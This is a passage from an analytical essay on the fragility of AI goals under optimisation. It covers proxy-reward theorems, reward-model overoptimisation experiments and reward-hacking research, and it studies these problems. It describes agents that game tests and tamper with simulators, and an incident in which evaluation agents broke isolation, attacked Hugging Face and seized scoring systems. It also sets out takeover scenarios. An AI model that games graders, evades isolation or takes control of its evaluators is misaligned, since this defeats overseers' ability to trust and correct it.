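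Grace is therefore right that goals can tolerate some errors well, but the size of an error in familiar cases is a poor guide to the damage it does under strong optimisation. If a learned goal gives even slight credit to the wrong thing, the optimiser can end up producing mostly that thing, provided it takes few enough resources to make.

### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Grace compares values to faces. A face without a nose no longer looks like a normal face, so faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense too. But while a child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, image generators hardly ever do. Almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits looked misshapen to her. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace guesses that writing values down this way seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that models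 learn from data.

The usual reply is that generating a typical face is a different task from finding the image that scores highest as a face. A generator produces images like those in its training data, but the highest-scoring image may not look like a face at all.

Suppose one in 10,000 generated images of faces is defective, and a scoring model rates the defective images above all the realistic ones. Someone who generates a single image gets a good one 99.99% of the time. Someone who generates 1,000 and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a defective image 9.5% of the time, and someone who does the same with 100,000 is practically certain to get one. The generator and the scorer are equally accurate in all three cases.

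Image classifiers do have flaws of this sort. The philosopher Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that they misclassify some altered images that wouldn't fool a person, yet can be reliable enough for real use, including on images unlike their training data. Whether a deployed AI is closer to the face generator or the maximiser depends on what it does with its concepts. A language model that writes whatever its training made likely is closer to the face generator, while a planner that scores a million plans is closer to the maximiser.

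Grace also argues, without relying on faces, that human values cover a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree about values after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside the region of human values would be no worse, in expectation, than some other person deciding the long-run future. She concludes that the question is how close an AI's values must be to human values, and that nobody knows the answer. She expects more training data to bring them closer, unless training produces a system that hides some other goal until release. Such a system's values could be arbitrarily far from the intended ones.

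Being as close as another person may be a low standard, though. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike in many ways and would support many of the same policies today. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it to contain nothing. Grace acknowledges that it might be a huge loss if someone else's values determined the future, but says that this problem would not be specific to AI.

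### Natural concepts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that many human concepts are natural ways to summarise the world, so a model could learn the version people use instead of one of countless wrong ones. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers such as temperature and pressure capture nearly everything about it that affects distant objects. A system that must predict the world with limited memory would therefore benefit from learning those numbers. Wentworth expects the same to hold for everyday concepts such as "tree", so that quite different minds would learn much the same ones.

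Carlsmith gives another reason to expect AI systems to have human concepts. Language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand words such as "honesty" and "harmlessness" before later training shapes their motives. Natural selection could not have made humans directly motivated by genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it until recently. Researchers who look inside models often find recognisable human concepts, although Carlsmith warns that researchers are also more likely to find concepts they can recognise.

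These arguments give more reason to expect a system to understand human concepts accurately than to expect it to have accurate goals. Carlsmith notes that a system can know what people mean by "helpful" without caring about it. Even natural concepts can become unclear in extreme cases. The concept "tree" works because existing trees resemble one another in many respects. A maximiser could build objects that have only some of those features, and people might not know whether to call them trees. "A good life" may also not be as natural a concept as "tree" or "temperature", since it may depend on details of human history and psychology that other minds have no reason to track.

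### Would an agent search for its own mistakes?

The reply to the face example assumes a system that searches for the highest score. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a capable agent need not work that way. A gardener deciding what to plant, for example, might compare a few plans with her idea of a good garden and choose the one she likes best. She doesn't look for a plan that would seem marvellous only because of a quirk in her judgement. If she learned of such a quirk, she would try to allow for it, because she wants a good garden and not just the experience of approving a plan.

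By contrast, an agent whose only aim is a high rating from an evaluator gains from every flaw in that evaluator, even if the evaluator is part of the agent. As the agent becomes more capable, it finds more flaws to exploit. Turner considers this design hopeless even for simple goals such as making diamonds. He would rather train agents to care about diamonds directly, so that they have no reason to look for plans that merely fool their own evaluation.

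Turner's argument protects against errors that the agent would count as errors. An agent that wants diamonds won't seek out a plan that it would wrongly predict to produce diamonds. But if its concept of a diamond includes some imitation, it will count a plan to fill a warehouse with imitations as a success. It has no reason to avoid that plan, which may well be the easiest one available. The fake engagement in the recommendation example is an error of this kind. Turner's objection therefore weakens the case that any imperfect evaluation leads to disaster, but it doesn't rule out an agent pursuing a wrong concept.

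The protection can also fail as optimisation increases. An agent that considers five plans will rarely find one that it badly overrates. If it generates a million plans and picks the one it rates highest, it will probably find such a plan without looking for it, like the user who picks from 100,000 faces. Selection by people can have the same effect. Developers who keep whichever copies or outputs score best will favour those that benefit from flaws in the scoring, even if no copy tries to exploit them.

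Self-modification is another possible route. Grace points out that no physical system has enough computation to maximise utility exactly, which would mean always taking the action with the highest expected value. Real agents only approximate this, and some hardly do so at all. She imagines a household robot made of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not invent new ways to tidy or tend to become a better maximiser. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* argues that a lot depends on how superintelligent systems arise. Those that result from explosive self-modification are likely to be utility maximisers, it argues, but if many agents with weaker goals build the next generation gradually, economic demand for trust and reliability may favour systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly.

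### Goals about actions

Carlsmith accepts the fragility argument for an AI that has long-term goals about the state of the world, where those goals aren't exactly right and the AI optimises them extremely hard. He agrees that the result would be roughly worthless by human standards, unless the AI's values give real weight to something exactly right. He thinks current training methods probably produce motives too strange to meet that standard. But he also thinks developers shouldn't be trying to build such a system, because even an AI with perfect long-term values might take control to realise them.

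Carlsmith would instead aim for AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power or resist correction. The motives that matter most for this are about actions rather than outcomes. An agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie now even if it predicts that honesty will lead it to tell five lies later, whereas an agent trying to minimise the number of lies in the world could justify a lie today. Carlsmith argues that motives about actions can work with less accurate concepts, because the agent's concept of a lie only has to work for the choices it actually faces. The agent isn't searching all possible futures for the one that scores highest on honesty.

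Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, recognises that this doesn't remove all the pressure on concepts. People will want AI systems to pursue results that take years, such as making a company profitable. If such a system also has a rule against lying, it may find a harmful plan that involves no lies by its own definition. The more options it has, the more likely that one of them gets around each rule. Carlsmith relies partly on restricting the options available to the AI, so that its motives don't have to withstand every possible temptation.

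### How much information does a safe goal need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) turns the fragility argument into a theorem. The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score on a proxy reward. The reward is *consequentialist*, meaning it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. An outcome here is a whole history of observations.

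One example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Since most outages come from protective shutdowns, the agent relaxes the sensor limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could rule out either trick once they knew about it, but the theorem concerns how much they would have to specify in advance.

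It uses these quantities:

- *Contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what the designers want. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless.
- *Primordial value* is the best expected true reward from skilfully maximising a reward function that contains no information about what the designers want. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to satisfy a random function of its camera images.
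- *Attainability* is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in.

Marklund and colleagues assume that contemporary value is well above primordial value, so arbitrary competence is worse than incompetence. They then pick a safety threshold between the two and call any expected result below it catastrophic, even if it doesn't involve extinction. The threshold can be no higher than what people would have had from a useless system.

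Theorem 1 adds two more assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and they reveal nothing about what the agent can attain. If the agent nevertheless reaches the safety threshold V, then

information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ (1/a) × D(V ‖ b).

Here a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and b is a baseline equal to primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that such uninformed optimisation obtains. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with probability V of landing heads and the other with probability b:

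D(V ‖ b) = V log2(V/b) + (1−V) log2((1−V)/(1−b)).

If the designers send the agent a fixed-length message and the agent builds the proxy from it, the message must also contain at least as many bits as the left-hand side.

### The toy case

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a simple case. Each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and designers want a safe result at least half the time. The paper also assumes that a randomly chosen policy is safe more often than a randomly chosen outcome. If 90% of policies are safe, contemporary value is 0.9 and primordial value is 0.001.

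Now suppose every outcome has a random label from 1 to 1,000,000. After the designers fix the proxy, one label is drawn at random, and only the outcomes with that label are attainable. The agent brings about whichever of these the proxy ranks highest. Each label has its own top-ranked outcome, and the designers don't know which label will be drawn, so on average half of these million outcomes must be safe.

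A favourite chosen without information has a one in 1,000 chance of being safe. Identifying a safe outcome every time would take about 10 bits per label. Doing so half the time takes about 5 bits, but the designers need only about 4 because they don't have to control which labels end up with a safe favourite. They can't learn about the outcomes under one label from facts about those under another, so the bits needed for each label add up. Concentrating the information on a few labels doesn't help, since the higher the success rate already is, the more bits it takes to raise it further.

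The general formula gives the same answer for a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and a highest attainability of one in a million:

D = 0.5 × log2(500) + 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.999) = 4.483 − 0.499 = 3.98 bits,

which comes to 3.98 million bits after multiplying by a million, or about half a megabyte. That is roughly the size of a novel in plain text. It would still be a lot to collect through simple preference judgements, because a choice between two answers gives at most one bit. If the selection of pairs reveals nothing by itself, the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons. The bound is also only a minimum, and half a megabyte of information could still produce an unsafe proxy.

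Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for a coding agent. Specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, they say, and a sufficient plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. These figures depend on a far smaller baseline, as the formula shows when the threshold stays at 0.5:

| Baseline | Highest attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | one in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
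| 0.001 | one in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 10^(−100) | one in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 10^(−100) | one in a billion | 21 gigabytes |
| 10^(−4.8 trillion) | one in a million | 1 million terabytes |

Lower attainability increases the total in direct proportion, but a lower baseline increases it only logarithmically. The total therefore reaches a terabyte per contingency only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The coding example reaches terabytes because it counts the bits needed to fully specify one particular outcome. Designers only need to identify some safe outcome, which takes about 40 bits if one outcome in a trillion is safe. Whether the real requirement is impractical depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the paper doesn't estimate independently.

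### What happens if the model can generalise?

A model that learns from examples uses what it knows about some cases to judge others, as Grace's face example illustrates. The assumption of independent rewards rules this out, because learning that poisoning one river is bad would then give the model no information about poisoning the next.

Theorem 2 allows a simple kind of generalisation, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability is now the probability that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in the group.

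Generalising across groups of similar outcomes can reduce the requirement enormously or not at all. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable. If those chances are independent, a given group has a 63% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, that chance is still only one in a million, and the bound stays at 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues use this second assumption, in a world without randomness, to argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. They reason that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, but acknowledge that assuming exact equality is extreme.

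For many human concepts that version seems too strong. "The grid keeps running and nobody has tampered with the sensors" covers a vast number of detailed histories, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them. But these histories aren't all equally good, since the grid could keep running while the agent did serious harm elsewhere. Excluding the harmful ones means dividing the group into smaller ones, which may be harder to attain. A safe goal might need fairly little information if Wentworth is right that natural concepts sort outcomes into large groups of similar value, but it needs much more if an optimiser can keep finding terrible outcomes inside every familiar category.

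### What if the designers can keep revising the goal?

In the toy case, the bound is 4 million bits almost entirely because the designers must prepare for every label in advance. If they could wait until they knew which label had come up, the bound would drop to about 4 bits. For this reason, Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning of human preferences, with designers giving feedback on what the agent does and the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They don't prove that this would avoid catastrophe. The conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attach to revising an objective would still apply, and the designers would also have to understand the proposed outcomes well enough to judge them.

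The theorem also requires that the proxy contain no information about the environment beyond what the true reward reveals. Proxies built on language models may not fit this condition well, because human writing describes both what people want and the world they live in. If a proxy contains some information about which situations will arise, its information about the true reward can be concentrated on those situations. Marklund and colleagues nevertheless say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces.

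A deployed model may not have a consequentialist objective at all. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the model with fixed weights. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a model isn't explicitly maximising an outcome-based reward, though it might behave as if it were. They leave the question of when such a model would be safe to future work. The theorem, like the earlier calculations, therefore applies to systems that search for the best action, not to those that simply carry out learned behaviour.

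### A little optimisation can still help

Theorem 3 drops the assumption of perfect maximisation. The agent starts with an equal mixture of the policies that look best without any information. It then shifts towards policies with a higher expected proxy reward, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from the starting mixture. A parameter λ sets the strength of the optimisation.

Marklund and colleagues prove that some proxy and some λ above zero do better than contemporary value, however little information the designers can provide. The proof assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in their true value. They call the result Goldilocks' Law, because improvement requires some optimisation but too much leads to catastrophe.

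Their proxy is a small multiple η of the true reward plus normally distributed noise. A slight increase in λ makes each policy more likely in proportion to how far its proxy score exceeds the average. The noise cancels out on average and the small true component doesn't, so the first bit of optimisation raises true value by about

λ × η × (variance in true value among the starting policies).

For example, two policies might look equally good in advance but have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, giving a variance of 0.01. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the expected true value rises from 0.5 to about 0.5001. Stronger optimisation or a better proxy could produce a larger gain, but the theorem doesn't give its size. It also doesn't guarantee a safe level of optimisation for every proxy, because if a proxy consistently scores worse policies higher, even the slightest optimisation lowers the expected true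 value.

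## What have experiments found as models grow more capable or search harder?

Marklund and colleagues proved that a little optimisation of a suitable proxy can help, but their theorem doesn't show when further optimisation starts to hurt. To find that point, experimenters need a task where they know the true reward. They usually write down a true reward, train or select a model on a different reward, and record both. The results show what a more capable system does with a wrong target that people gave it, but they are less direct evidence about a goal that formed by accident inside a model.

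### Larger networks and a wrong reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies by reinforcement learning, then scored the agents by the true reward. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

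In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that have to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second if nobody merges, and all 21 cars travel at 20 if the last car merges. Stopping on the ramp then raises the average speed, and so the reward, from 20 to 23.8, even though one car never arrives.

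As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five the fall was abrupt, because above a certain size the agents switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies by what was wrong with them:

| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right considerations, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
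| A different measure of the same concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, applied to too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the earlier calculations for the recommendation system, where giving credit for fake engagement destroyed nearly all the value and using the wrong weights destroyed little.

Some of the declines depend on whose goal counts as the true one. In the insulin task, larger networks kept the patient healthier but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger networks used more than that. A doctor might well call the same result an improvement. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as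 possible did no harm at all, because larger networks flew better and also scored more points. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Training for longer on a Riverraid proxy that under-penalised jerky flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed about the same. Giving the COVID agent more test results had a similar effect, though the true reward fell only slightly. The last two results don't fit the idea of amplification as getting better at the proxy, because the agents didn't get better at it. They had more policies to choose from, and the ones they settled on happened to be worse by the true reward.

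A designer who checked the proxies beforehand would probably have approved most of them, because proxy and true reward had a clear positive correlation in nearly every case, even in agents that went on to exploit the difference. Tracking results as networks grew wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because the results from smaller networks showed little sign of an abrupt change to come. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

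### Searching harder against a reward model

Unlike the agents in those simulations, which learned from scratch, language models are already competent before anyone optimises them against a proxy. The proxy is usually a reward model trained on human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a language model against such a proxy before its answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights), which they called the gold model. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and used the gold model to score the results.

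They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, relative to where it started, followed one of two curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence.

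Suppose for illustration that α = 1 and β = 0.2. The best-of-n peak then comes at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers to each question. Sampling 60,000 answers loses only 7% of the peak gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. With numbers like these, best-of-n can over-optimise, but it is hard to do so by accident. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve on samples of up to 1,000 answers and then ran the experiment with 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well, which is a stronger test than fitting it to them afterwards.

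Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They look more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores and reaches a higher peak gold score. Adding a penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. It only made training stop earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

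The gap also cannot come from independent, normally distributed noise alone, because the gold score would then have kept rising instead of declining.

Developers can reduce the damage by collecting fresh judgements and retraining the reward model along the way. If they split the distance d into k equal stages, and the coefficients stay the same at each stage, the reinforcement learning formula gives

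R = k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the final gold score and leaves the α term unchanged. The gain can't continue indefinitely, because the formula presumably stops holding over very short distances.

All of these results are limited by the fact that the gold model is itself a proxy for people. The experiment can't detect any mistake that the gold model shares with the proxy model, so Gao and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on over-optimisation.

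### Did larger language models over-optimise more?

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger language model over-optimises more. They optimised models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model, then repeated the comparison with a much larger reward model. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but it did not over-optimise more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

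This is some evidence against the idea that capability by itself amplifies a wrong goal, since the larger model would then be expected to peak earlier or show a wider gap. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and the fivefold difference between them is small compared with the range in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues also say that their models were not powerful enough for adversarial Goodhart, where a system deliberately games the measure. Their result therefore covers models that drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, but not a model that works out how it is being scored.

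The size of the reward model mattered much more than the capability of the model it judged, which made little difference to the amount of over-optimisation in these experiments. Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and so did more training data, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model of any size did barely better than chance.

A newer study puts a limit on how much search can achieve with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move the policy by at most K nats. They prove that

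average gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given answer is a candidate for a given question. While K is the smaller term, more search can help. Once the term with M is smaller, the bound stops rising however hard the system searches, because the data doesn't contain the information needed to pick a better answer. More data raises the limit very slowly. Even with p = 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by only 8%.

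Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per question. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve fitted closely (R² = 0.992), but log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact shape is uncertain. A curve proportional to M fitted badly (0.571). They found the same slow growth when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

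These experiments used an outside scorer, and a model's own learned standards might behave differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests a case somewhat closer to a learned goal. Direct alignment methods train the language model on preferences without a separate reward model, so any proxy they produce must be in the model itself. Quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, still followed Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, so over-optimisation doesn't need a separate scorer. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that a more capable model may learn a less crude proxy. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

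### Ability and inclination

By 2025 and 2026, much of the discussion had moved from models that drift towards a reward model's errors to models that cheat on tasks. Here it helps to separate two quantities:

cheating rate = chance of finding an exploit × chance of using one that the model has found.

How often a model cheats depends on its ability to find exploits and its inclination to use them. Suppose a weak model finds an exploit in 5% of its tasks and uses half of those, so it cheats 2.5% of the time. A stronger model finds one in 60% of tasks and uses a tenth of them, so it cheats 6% of the time. Cheating has more than doubled, although the inclination to cheat has fallen by four fifths. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would wrongly conclude that the stronger model was more inclined to cheat.

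A model's ability to exploit a proxy almost certainly grows with its general capability. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort exploits into levels by what the model exploits. The levels rise from padding answers or flattering the user, to inventing reasoning for a guessed answer, to playing on the judge's biases, to tampering with the tests or tools. Nearly any language model can write a longer answer, but tampering with a test without breaking the program takes some skill. They argue that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, because stronger optimisers find more of the cases where a simple score doesn't distinguish good work from bad. That seems right for the higher levels, but Gao and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes counts against it at the lowest level.

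*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI report by Rogero, similarly finds that more capable recent models hack in more sophisticated ways, that models increasingly cheat on tests, and that they may cheat more severely when they get stuck or when something blocks an easier path. The last finding makes models harder to compare. On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger model gets stuck less often, so it might cheat less. But people give stronger models harder tasks, where they may get stuck as often as their predecessors did on easier ones and be better at finding ways around the obstacle.

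A model's inclination to cheat probably comes from training. The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes hypothetical training environments in which nobody is available to answer a question or accept a partial result. Only persisting with the task earns reward, so a model trained in many such environments could learn the rule "never stop, no matter what." In this account, the inclination stays the same as the model becomes more capable, but the model can exploit smaller and smaller flaws in the grader. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models that succeeded at one exploit generally got better at using or discovering others.

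Another forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, collects cases where the cheating looks intentional. In one, researchers at Palisade asked language models to win at chess against a powerful engine, and some models cheated instead of trying to outplay it. Such cases show that the inclination to cheat exists, but they can't show whether it grows with capability, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each example.

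Cheating can also distort measurements of capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. A chart of cheating against capability is therefore partly circular, because cheating affects both measures.

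A cleaner experiment would hold either inclination or ability fixed. Experimenters could show every model the same exploit, so that only inclination varies, or tell every model to cheat, so that only ability varies. Pan and colleagues' simulations are close to the second design, since their agents learned only from the proxy. Their results are good evidence that the ability to exploit a wrong reward grows with capability, but they provide no evidence about whether inclination does.

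### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation of computer security skills attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. The agents were not working for customers. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, which investigated separately, also reported that month. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

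Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the events in a series of lectures in Toronto in November. In his account, as reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the agents first found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks. They then realised they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed, and looked for information about how the evaluators were judging them. Within a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high scores.

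METR's finding about motive is the most relevant part for learned goals. An agent that wanted to solve the security problems would have little use for details of the scorer, but one that had learned in training to pursue scores would find them very useful, even in a situation unlike any training task. The behaviour is therefore decent evidence that the agent had learned to pursue scores, and it spread well beyond the setting where pursuing them was harmless.

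The incident is limited evidence. The agents were taking a test, so they had arguably been asked for a high score, and the incident doesn't show what they would do on a job with no visible scorer. Rogero does conclude that cheating isn't limited to tests, so this objection is weaker than it would have been a few years ago. The 700 agents also weren't independent observations, because they were exchanging messages and a bad idea from a few could have spread to the rest. About 500 didn't join, although they presumably had similar training. Finally, the evaluation included no weaker models for comparison, so we can't tell whether these agents were more inclined to cheat or only better able to act on an existing inclination.

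### What Christiano infers from it

According to the summary that 80,000 Hours published with his lectures, Christiano argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He thinks the Hugging Face incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles or aim for complete control.

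In an October interview in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano called the harms so far "very small-scale" but said that similar failures in much more powerful systems might be irreversible. His argument is mainly about ability. If the same inclination persists in far more capable systems, people may turn out to be the main threat to the score an agent is trying to protect, and the agent may be able to act against them.

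He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies develop AI as fast as they can, and adds that any such number is a subjective opinion. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The big changes in his thinking since then concern how quickly AI research is speeding up, so the more alarming tone of the lectures shouldn't count as further evidence that models have become more likely to pursue high scores.

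The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, accepts that the agents wanted high scores but argues that this need not lead to a takeover. Zvi largely agrees with Christiano but lists several ways a similar incident could end better. An AI could take its reward and then have no interest in further control. It could be put off by the risks, or come to want reward in some broader sense. People might also notice while they could still undo the damage.

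The first possibility is the most interesting because scores usually have a maximum. An agent that has given itself full marks and has a 99% chance of keeping them can raise that chance by at most one percentage point. Seizing more computers to gain that point would make little sense if the attempt carried even a small risk of discovery. The objectives in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model were different because they always gave the optimiser a reason to take more resources.

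Christiano's conclusion holds only if the agent's goal is more open-ended than a high score on one test. The agent might care about every score it will ever receive, so that controlling the grader stays useful after the first test. Or it might care so much about certainty that it would put great effort into gaining the last percentage point. Zvi thinks that sufficiently difficult tasks would push an agent towards taking over the grading process, and that such a takeover could plausibly escalate. Training consists of a huge number of separately graded tasks, and it isn't obvious whether a model learns to pursue the current task's score or scores in general. One way to find out would be to give a model full marks at the start, tell it that nothing can change them, and see whether it still looks for the scorer.

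## Do more capable models pursue a wrong goal more consistently?

An agent that switches between a proxy goal and other goals from step to step won't get very far towards any of them. Suppose each step of a long task moves the world 0.1 units towards the proxy, plus a random movement with a standard deviation of 1 unit. After 100 steps, the consistent movements add up to 10 units, and the random ones, which partly cancel, typically come to about 10 as well. After 10,000 steps, the consistent movements total 1,000 units and the random ones only about 100. A bias too small to notice in a single step can therefore decide the outcome of a long task, but only if its direction stays the same.

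Researchers disagree about whether more capable models pursue a wrong goal more consistently. Some have found that models' mistakes become less consistent on longer tasks, while others have found that larger models have more coherent preferences. Both findings can be true, because making a mistake on a test is different from preferring one outcome to another.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

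Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias² is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error.

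If a model's code passes an automatic test in 27 of 30 attempts, its error is 0.1, made up of 0.01 bias² and 0.09 variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. If it passes in only 3 of 30, its error is 0.9, made up of 0.81 bias² and 0.09 variance, so its error-incoherence is 10%. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. For a large set of equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt would pass if the model tried the same test again.

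Hägele and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), SWE-bench tasks in which a model fixes real software bugs over a series of actions, and safety questions, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they placed ten different sets of worked examples before each question and sampled three answers with each set.

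### Longer tasks, larger models and more attempts

The clearest finding from Hägele and colleagues is that a model's errors were less consistent on questions it reasoned about for longer. In the coding tasks, errors were also less consistent when the model took more actions.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the link between longer reasoning and inconsistency. To check this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer and shorter halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. This is better evidence, but it still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. Some questions may have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and several others that need a long argument. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers for reasons that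 have little to do with the model.

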